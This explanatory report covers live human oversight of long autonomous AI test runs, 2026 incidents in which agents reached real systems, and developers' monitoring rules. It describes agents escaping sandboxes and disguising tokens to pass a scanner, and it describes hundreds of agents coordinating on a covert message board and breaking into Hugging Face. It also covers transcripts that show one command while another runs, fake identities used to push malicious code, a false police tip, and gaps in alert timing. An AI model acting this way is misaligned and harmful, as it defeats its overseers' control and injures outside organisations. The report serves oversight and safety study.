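# Live human oversight of long autonomous AI test runs

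## What long autonomous test runs are, and the ways a person can oversee them

In a long autonomous test run, an artificial intelligence (AI) system attempts a task that takes many steps, often over hours or days, with few or no people following each step. Companies that build AI models use these runs to train a model, measure what it can do before release, and try it out on their own work. Outside evaluators use them to assess a model independently. Live human oversight means that someone watches a run as it happens and can stop it early enough to affect the outcome. Oversight became a pressing issue in 2026, when several test runs reached real systems and developers tightened their rules on who or what must watch a run and who may stop it.

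### One task from start to stop

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described an example test task in which the model must remove duplicates from a large data set where the same entry may appear in slightly different forms. METR estimated that tasks at this level take a person four to sixteen hours.

An AI model on its own only produces output such as text. Testers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. For example, an agent asked to merge duplicate customer records in a file might begin with a command to open the file and list its columns. The scaffold runs the command and returns the list, and that exchange is one turn. Some turns later, the agent has written a matching program, tried it on a sample, found that it merged two different customers, and started on a correction.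 The run ends when the agent submits an answer, reaches a limit on time or computation, or is stopped by a person. The transcript records the model's outputs, its tool actions, the results and any visible reasoning.

The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can reach. For this task, the sandbox could hold the data, a programming language and little else. If the agent needs a software library from the internet, the tester has to place a copy inside or open a connection. Each connection loosens the containment, meaning the limits on which networks, credentials and systems the agent can reach.

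Deduplication is a long-horizon task because its steps depend on one another. Debugging a complex system also qualifies in METR's sense, because each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Dependence between steps also makes a long run hard to supervise, because a person who opens the transcript at turn 200 may need much of what came before to judge what the agent is doing.

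### How long agents work unaided

The best-known figures come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the human task duration at which the agent's chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

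Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval for the twelve-hour figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection has few very long tasks and the newest models could complete nearly all the tasks in it. METR has since marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

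Figures from everyday work are lower. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimates that in October 2026 its researchers' agents finished 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures and OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not by itself show that the agents became more capable. The estimates also differ widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code for running and serving models.

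Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data refute the benchmark figures. For an 80% success rate, Naam reconstructs a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a different capability index, not a METR measurement, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. A gap in this direction is still believable, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier work.

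Neither number is much use for oversight, because an agent that fails at its task can still run for hours and do damage on the way. How long a run lasts matters more to the person watching it, but the public evidence on this is mostly anecdotal. In January 2026 the chief executive of the coding company Cursor wrote that a swarm of agents had worked for a week without human intervention on a web browser that "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a guide to its coding agent, attributes longer runs to agents that stay coherent for longer and recover from errors without losing track of the task.

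### Training, evaluation and use by staff

In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a developer has the model work on tasks in sandboxes, scores the results, and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. This takes very large numbers of runs. If the scoring rewards a forbidden shortcut and nobody notices, the model becomes more likely to take it again, which doesn't happen in runs outside training.

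A capability evaluation before release is smaller and more deliberate. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR used the model through an API, which means the developer hosted the model and METR sent it requests. In this setup, the developer can end a run by cutting the connection, and the evaluator can end it by shutting down the tools, but the evaluator is the one in a position to see what the agent does in the sandbox.

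Trial use by staff looks least like a test, because the agent works on the company's own code and computers, where an error affects a real system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation, and growing numbers of researchers running four or more agents at once. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. But an intervention in these statistics generally means steering an agent that has gone off track in its work, rather than catching one that has exceeded its permissions.

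Released models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and filters block dangerous exchanges. In capability evaluations, evaluators often switch these safeguards off because a refusal hides what the model could do. If a model declines to look for a weakness in a practice network, for example, the tester doesn't learn whether it could find one.

A determined thief could also get past a model's refusals by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and training the copy further for harmful work. METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomous capabilities covers this case. It calls for testers to improve the model's performance through extra training, better prompts and better scaffolds, and the standard for their effort is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. The agent under test may therefore be more capable than the released product and less inclined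 to refuse, so the sandbox and the people or monitors watching the run have to prevent harm that the missing safeguards might have prevented.

### Four forms of human oversight

Suppose the agent in the deduplication run finds a password to a live customer database, which someone left in the sandbox by mistake, and sets out to check its matches against the real records. A person's options for responding depend on how closely they are overseeing the run.

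Step approval is the closest form of oversight. The agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts, either at every step or only for certain actions, such as opening a network connection. If the approver sees the login command and refuses it, the agent never touches the database. Step approval can prevent any single action that the approver recognises as harmful. It is much less effective against a command that starts a long program the agent wrote ten turns earlier, and if the approver allows an action they have misunderstood, the mistake will come to light only afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that approval can become box-ticking, a "veneer of human oversight" over an automated process. They are especially doubtful about code, where even a system's developers often do not understand the effects of a change.

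When a person watches a run, they follow it as it unfolds, and the agent does not wait for them. The watcher has halt authority, meaning both the right and the technical means to stop the run. Someone who has to find a manager first does not, for most purposes, have that authority. By the time the watcher reads the login command, the agent has probably logged in and perhaps made a first query. The watcher can only discover those steps after they happen, but can still prevent later ones, such as copying or altering records. Manheim and Homewood point out that whether watching helps depends on how fast the system acts and the harm occurs, compared with human attention and reaction time.

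A person on call for alerts reads nothing until an automated monitor, software that is often itself an AI model, flags the run. Passing the alert to a person, or first to a stronger monitor, is called escalation. One person can cover many runs this way, but the monitor has to detect the login before the person can open the transcript, work out what has happened and act. The agent carries on during this time unless the system pauses it automatically, so the person can prevent only what it would do afterward, and can prevent nothing if the monitor misses the login. Being on call counts as live oversight only when the response arrives in time to matter, and it may not if the agent uses a password within seconds.

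After-the-fact review starts once the run has ended. The reviewer can discover the login, warn the owner of the database, throw out the score and remove the password before the next run, but cannot prevent anything that happened in the finished run. The reviewer may also miss the login, since an audit of logs works only if the auditors can recognise what they are looking at. Manheim and Homewood note that further review can make up for a reader's ordinary mistakes, but not for a lack of the understanding needed to find that type of failure.

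### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood wrote their paper because people use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work that belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event, often to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against them. They call the two together "supervision". They also argue that any oversight meant to prevent something needs a control that can prevent it. In the example, seeing the login doesn't protect the records unless someone can also cut the connection.

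A person watching a run live can count as a form of either oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood class real-time human monitoring as "active oversight", and monitoring in which people respond to alerts as "passive oversight", but they also list real-time human judgment among the things control can rest on. They accept this overlap and say the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, a factory line with a human quality inspector can be seen as an automated process under outside oversight, or as a single system with a control inside it.

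This report uses "oversight" more broadly, as developers and evaluators ordinarily do. The term covers all four forms above, including the power to refuse a step or halt a run, parts of which Manheim and Homewood would call control. They would also call limits set in advance on what an agent can reach control, but this report calls them "containment". Manheim and Homewood count adversarial testing before release as a form of oversight of the model. In this report, oversight applies to the test run itself, which needs supervision even though its purpose is to make the model safer.

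### How evaluators supervised early agents

Goldman writes that when ChatGPT was new, its models could stay on a task for only seconds, and that better models later managed minutes and then hours. A person could in principle have followed the short runs turn by turn, but METR's March 2024 protocol did not require this. Testers were to run the model on the whole set of tasks, and someone was then to read the transcript of each run that scored below the maximum and determine why. This was meant to protect the measurement, because a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction can make a capable model look weak. The check did not cover runs with full marks, so it could have missed an agent that earned them by a forbidden method.

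METR already treated human attention as scarce, listing the amount of human oversight or interaction an evaluation needs as a practical limit on realistic tasks, alongside the cost of computation and legal or ethical restrictions. It wanted a protocol that a small team could finish in around a month. Most of the tasks it described were short by later standards, but its scale of task lengths went up to work that would take a person 64 to 256 hours. METR expected that mature versions of the protocol might partly automate transcript checking.

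A time-horizon evaluation in 2026 consists of about 1,000 runs, six for each task, which in theory take about a day. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the agent may have gained its score through a loophole, and several people then review the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so a reviewer may first open a suspicious transcript days after the agent has stopped.

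## The test runs of 2026 that went wrong, and how each was noticed

Reading a transcript days late does little harm if the agent stayed in its sandbox, but during 2026 a number of agents did not. These agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, acted on computers and websites that belonged to other people, sometimes while an outside evaluator was running the test. Most of these were control incidents, in which an agent, without being instructed to, took significant actions that breached its operator's limits or oversight. Some agents broke through a barrier. Others used an internet connection that testers had left open by mistake, or had opened on purpose without foreseeing how the agent would use it.

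### Barriers that agents broke through

The smallest of these cases involved an unreleased OpenAI model, trained to work on one problem for very long periods and used by a limited group of staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the model took on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that let it post there, whereas earlier models had given up. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model disguised the token to get past the scanner and explained what it was doing in its comments to the user.

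OpenAI says it found the problems by monitoring this use, which led it to pause access. It does not say when it discovered either event, or which person or system noticed. Someone watching the contest run with the authority to halt it would have had most of an hour to prevent the GitHub post, provided they understood what the model was looking for. OpenAI warns that each step of such a sequence can look acceptable.

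The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, was far larger. It grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must use a software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. In July OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained for persistence, with some safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network, and that server could reach the internet.

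In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent whose task was impossible offline tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file, and over the following weeks such notes turned into a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know what the board was or why it mattered.

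A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This decision is the strongest evidence in these cases against relying on a person to respond to alerts, because the alert worked and responders correctly identified the source. The staff may have given this advice because scanning a network looks like normal behaviour in a hacking test.

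By then agents had administrator rights on the package server, and they kept using those rights until their traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to the break-in, and they took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents got out again on 8 July through a different flaw.

From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, collected credentials and copied some private data. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its part in the attack after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity around the package server's accounts. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realized they had been tracking the same stolen credentials.

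Stopping every run took much longer than stopping one. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but another copy turned up on 29 July. The attack on Hugging Face was over before responders took any of these steps. It had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish.

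Those investigators were two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, though the investigators describe these agents as often unreliable. A person watching a single run might have seen one agent find the board, but only a person or system comparing runs could have seen that hundreds were working together.

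The investigation also found that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both statements could be true, since a log can be complete and unaltered and still contain a misleading command. Either way, a reviewer can't assume that every command shown in such a transcript is the one that ran.

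The alerts in June and July all came from tools that monitor networks and accounts. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's visible reasoning. It already used them on many training runs and most coding work by staff, but not on these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques on this kind of behaviour since the incident. A page also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the run, as the June alert had shown.

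On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of a restricted training environment, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. The model reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The system that should then have automatically ended the run failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI had strengthened its security after July, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes those upgrades as insufficient. Still, the time taken to detect a breach had fallen from days to minutes.

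### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six used test environments built by Irregular, a company that assesses models for security risks. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

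In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and attacked it. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library that programmers install Python code from. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

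Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intervened in any of these runs. PyPI's automated security system, which had no information about the test, removed the malicious package. The research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July, by reading transcripts. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

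Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It is less clear who was supposed to read them. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office noted that Anthropic's previous reply had not answered the question.

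According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its log monitoring missed the attacks because a hacking test fills the logs with suspicious-looking activity, and existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate attacks too. The real intrusions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This makes it hard to judge from an agent's actions alone whether it is attacking the right target. It is less of an excuse for missing an open connection, because in a test meant to be offline, any successful contact with an outside address is a warning sign, however ordinary the attack that follows.

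Other developers had similar incidents in the same environments. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI models had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target, according to OpenAI's (2026) post on outside evaluations. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organisation, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google knew by July but confirmed it only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked (Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*). Google said it had seen no need to disclose the intrusions publicly because its model ended each one once it identified the company as real.

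Irregular describes all of this as one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents arose in three different scenarios.

### Internet access that testers granted on purpose

In late July, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack, across seven models and 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

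In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Willison reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the episode.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. No other organisation in these cases is known to have stopped everything so soon after the first alert. But AISI was also lucky. It had nothing in place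 to watch the evaluation itself, and general network monitoring raised the alert only because the agent used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. An agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have gone on longer.

The test Anthropic disclosed on 9 October was much simpler. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Whether Claude breached the operator's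 limits therefore depends on how one reads "destructive".

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. The police system had treated the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up, but the department still called the delay unacceptable. The same disclosure covered Claude models that exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data offered only for a fee. Two sources told *The New York Times*, which Willison quotes, that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website.

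Someone watching live would most likely have read the murder tip only after it was sent, but requiring human approval before each form submission could have stopped it.

Outsiders uncovered another group of cases. OpenAI agents with controlled web access for research tasks had been using public wikis as a message board. They made their first test edits on 11 May. Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, described the activity in September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks. Three of the four researchers then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found traces of agent activity.

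On 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Transluce, an outside evaluator, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this report when Condon (2026) covered the story in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

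### Time from first action to discovery

The table shows how long the developer or evaluator running each test took to notice the incident, as far as the dates are public. Where only the month is known, the delay is given as a range. The table includes a fourth Anthropic incident, from January, which the company found only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

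| Incident | Route out | First known action | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Barrier defeated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, package server in training runs | Barrier defeated | 8 May | Late May, internal team | About 2½ weeks |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | Barrier defeated | 11 July | 20 July, after a security alert on 19 July | 9 days |
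| OpenAI, restricted training environment | Barrier defeated | 20 September | Same day, monitoring | 15 minutes |
| Anthropic, earliest of three incidents | Open by mistake | April | 23–24 July, transcript review | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Open by mistake | January | August, wider log search | 6 to 8 months |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Open by mistake | Unknown | By 29 July | Unknown |
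| Meta model at Irregular | Open by mistake | Unknown | By 5 August | Unknown |
| Google models at Irregular | Open by mistake | May | By July | 3 months at most |
| AISI cyber ranges | Open by design | 25 July | 28 July, network alert | 3 days |
| Anthropic, false police tip | Open by design | 18 July | 28 September, test logs | 72 days |
| Anthropic, visa forms | Open by design | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
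| OpenAI agents on public wikis | Open by design | 11 May | Unknown; public in September | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | Unclear | May | Unknown; public in September | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents on US government sites | Unclear | Summer | Unknown; public on 25 September | Unknown |

Automated alerts revealed problems after delays of minutes to nine days, while problems found by someone reviewing old records went unnoticed for months. None of the dated discoveries came from someone watching a run live, except possibly the late-May sighting at OpenAI, whose circumstances the company has not described in detail.

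Breaking a barrier also seems to leave more traces. OpenAI's agents scanned a network, crashed a server and created unusual account activity, and each of these set off an alarm. Claude could get online from Irregular's environments without doing anything like this, and no alarm is known to have gone off. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, and the alarms at OpenAI did not prevent the attack.

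Noticing a problem did not always lead to a prompt stop. AISI stopped everything within an hour of its alert. OpenAI's September run continued for two and a half hours after its alert because a machine failed, and the June evaluation continued because people allowed it to.

### Faulty setup or misaligned behaviour

Anthropic and Irregular mostly blame the test setup. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" is roughly what this report calls the scaffold). Claude's task was to attack a target, and its prompt described everything within reach as simulated, but it could reach the internet. Anthropic adds that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. Irregular goes further, arguing that the affected website was so poorly protected that the episode reveals nothing notable about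 any model's capabilities or behaviour.

OpenAI also admits to setup failures, including flaws in its sandbox and monitors that weren't running. But it describes its models' behavior as misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developer intended, and identifies four patterns. The agents cheated to get better scores, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on the company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on a message board. Some agents that saw the same board refused to take part.

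The setup is a good explanation for an agent that had good reason to think it was in a simulation, but a poor one for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real and continued each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepts that how far that model went fell short of ideal behaviour. Irregular may be right that the break-in is little evidence of capability, but the models also differed in their behaviour, specifically in whether they stopped after recognising a real victim.

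OpenAI's own figures show how much the tester's choices matter. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. When OpenAI later tested how readily its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT. Because the rate varies this much with the conditions, the behavior is partly a product of the setup, even if it is also misaligned.

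In one evaluation, AISI found that a faulty prompt had led some agents to believe the task had no solution within its limits, but that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not determine whether or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The two causes require different kinds of oversight. A tester can check for an open connection or an impossible task before the run starts. But when an agent knows about a limit and looks for a way around it, someone or something has to catch this during the run and be able to tell it apart from the attack the agent was asked to carry out.

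### Missing cases and missing comparisons

The table includes only incidents that were noticed and made public. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and Google spoke because a newspaper asked. Some undiscovered incidents may have gone unnoticed for longer than any in the table, so the delays listed are probably shorter than the true average.

The rates can't be compared either. Anthropic's was about 1 in 23,500 (six of 141,006 runs), and AISI's was about 1 in 12 (ten of 122). Anthropic's covers a large mix of evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI's comes from one difficult evaluation in which every agent had internet access and the filters were off, and AISI was counting because it already knew that something had gone wrong. Neither rate is an estimate of how often a typical long run goes wrong.

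There is little independent evidence about the people involved. OpenAI set the period for the METR and Redwood Research investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators worked almost entirely on transcripts from 7 July onwards. The investigation did not cover the training runs in May or OpenAI's own investigation. Everything publicly known about the late-May sighting and the on-call advice of 27 June comes from OpenAI.

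No one has repeated one of these runs with a person watching. The closest comparison is a test in which OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where its long-running model had misbehaved, after adding new safeguards that included an automated monitor able to pause the session. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, the model did not always try the same thing again, and no person was watching the test. AISI's staff found the malicious code soon after an alert identified the machine, so it is unclear whether they would have spotted it without the alert while 122 runs were under way.

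## What developers and evaluators now require while a test is running

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August require an automated monitor that brings in people when it raises an alert. OpenAI kept this arrangement in November. Even after the incidents of 2026, none of these rules requires anyone to watch an ordinary evaluation or training run live.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, gives three reasons for strict controls on research, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). First, agents in training take large numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Second, the models have not yet finished the safety training and reviews needed for release. Third, research can involve far bigger setups than the public gets, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes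 problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

### Where a person has to watch

Anthropic asks for a human observer at one stage, before an evaluation begins. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to break out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This should happen "under close human supervision", without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic says it follows the same practices in its own tests.

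A person is useful at this stage because the tester has told the agent to do what a monitor would normally flag. This human supervision applies only to the rehearsal. For the evaluation that follows, which may consist of thousands of runs, Anthropic asks for continuous monitoring by a model or a set of fixed rules.

Irregular, whose test environments let models from several developers reach real systems, says it is "significantly expanding the manual review of model actions and behavior during evaluations". This could mean that someone reads an agent's actions while it is working, or that someone reads finished runs while others are still going. Irregular does not say what share of runs its staff will read, how soon they will read them, or whether a reader may stop a run, so an outsider could not check whether it was keeping its promise. It also calls manual review "insufficient (though still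 necessary)" because of the amount of data. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations.

When OpenAI's own staff use agents, the person who set the task often has the final say. OpenAI says a monitor can pause sessions of the long-running model that posted to GitHub against instructions and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Staff who use Codex, the company's coding agent, must generally also run Auto-Review, which checks operations that look risky and refers them back to the user. Both arrangements are closer to step approval than to watching. They leave the decision to someone who knows the task well but also wants it finished, and they are hard to apply to an evaluation with thousands of agents and no individual user.

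### OpenAI's August rules

OpenAI decides which runs to monitor mainly by how capable the model is. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, already required safeguards during development for any model at this level, whether or not the company planned to release it.

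OpenAI put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The monitors were meant to trigger a security response to "review and interrupt" high-risk activity. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, set out the fuller rules. They require monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, they require monitoring whenever the model uses tools, for any purpose. 日本時事新聞 reports that the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was about the same size as Sol. The rules would therefore probably cover a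 repeat of that test. They apply regardless of how long a run lasts or how many agents it involves.

In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to stronger automated investigators. By late October, the system had four automated layers before the last step, "Human response".

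Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a "critical security boundary", it sends a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams "cannot conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are "expected to pause the activity".

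The important change in the August rules is that staff need a conclusive reason to let a run continue after an alert, so they must stop it if they are unsure. In June, on-call staff traced a network scan to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The new rules might have changed that outcome, since the responders had also found agents exchanging messages and moving around the network. But staff who consider scanning normal in a hacking test could still confidently dismiss the alert as a false positive.

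The wording also allows for delay. OpenAI "aims" to send the alert on time, and staff are "expected" to pause the run, which is weaker than saying they must. Three teams receive the alert, and OpenAI does not say who decides if the researchers want to continue and the security team does not.

### One alert, minute by minute

Suppose an agent built on a model as capable as Sol is taking a hacking test that is meant to be offline. At 14:00 it finds a gap in the network filter and connects to a real company's server.

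At 14:05, five minutes after the connection, the first layer of monitoring marks the activity as concerning, which starts the first 30-minute limit. The automated investigators read the agent's commands, its visible reasoning and the earlier part of the run, and conclude that the agent has probably crossed a critical boundary. The system pages the three teams at 14:35, the latest time that meets OpenAI's target.

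The teams now have until 15:05, if their 30 minutes started when they were paged. Someone has to open the transcript, work out which server the agent has reached, and check whether it belongs to the test. If they confirm the breach at 14:45, they can pause the run immediately. If they conclude that the server is part of the exercise, the run continues. If they still can't tell at 15:05, they are expected to pause it.

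In the slowest version, the agent can work on a real company's server for 65 minutes while OpenAI stays within both of its limits. That is long enough for serious harm. After Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

People can start reviewing real alerts faster than this. In the breach of 20 September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after monitoring detected the problem, according to 日本時事新聞, but the run still went on for about two and a half hours. The automatic stop had failed, but if the August limit applied to that alert, staff should have paused the run roughly two hours earlier.

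Neither limit covers the time before the monitor flags anything. If an agent breaks out on Monday and the monitor first flags it on Thursday, OpenAI can still meet both limits.

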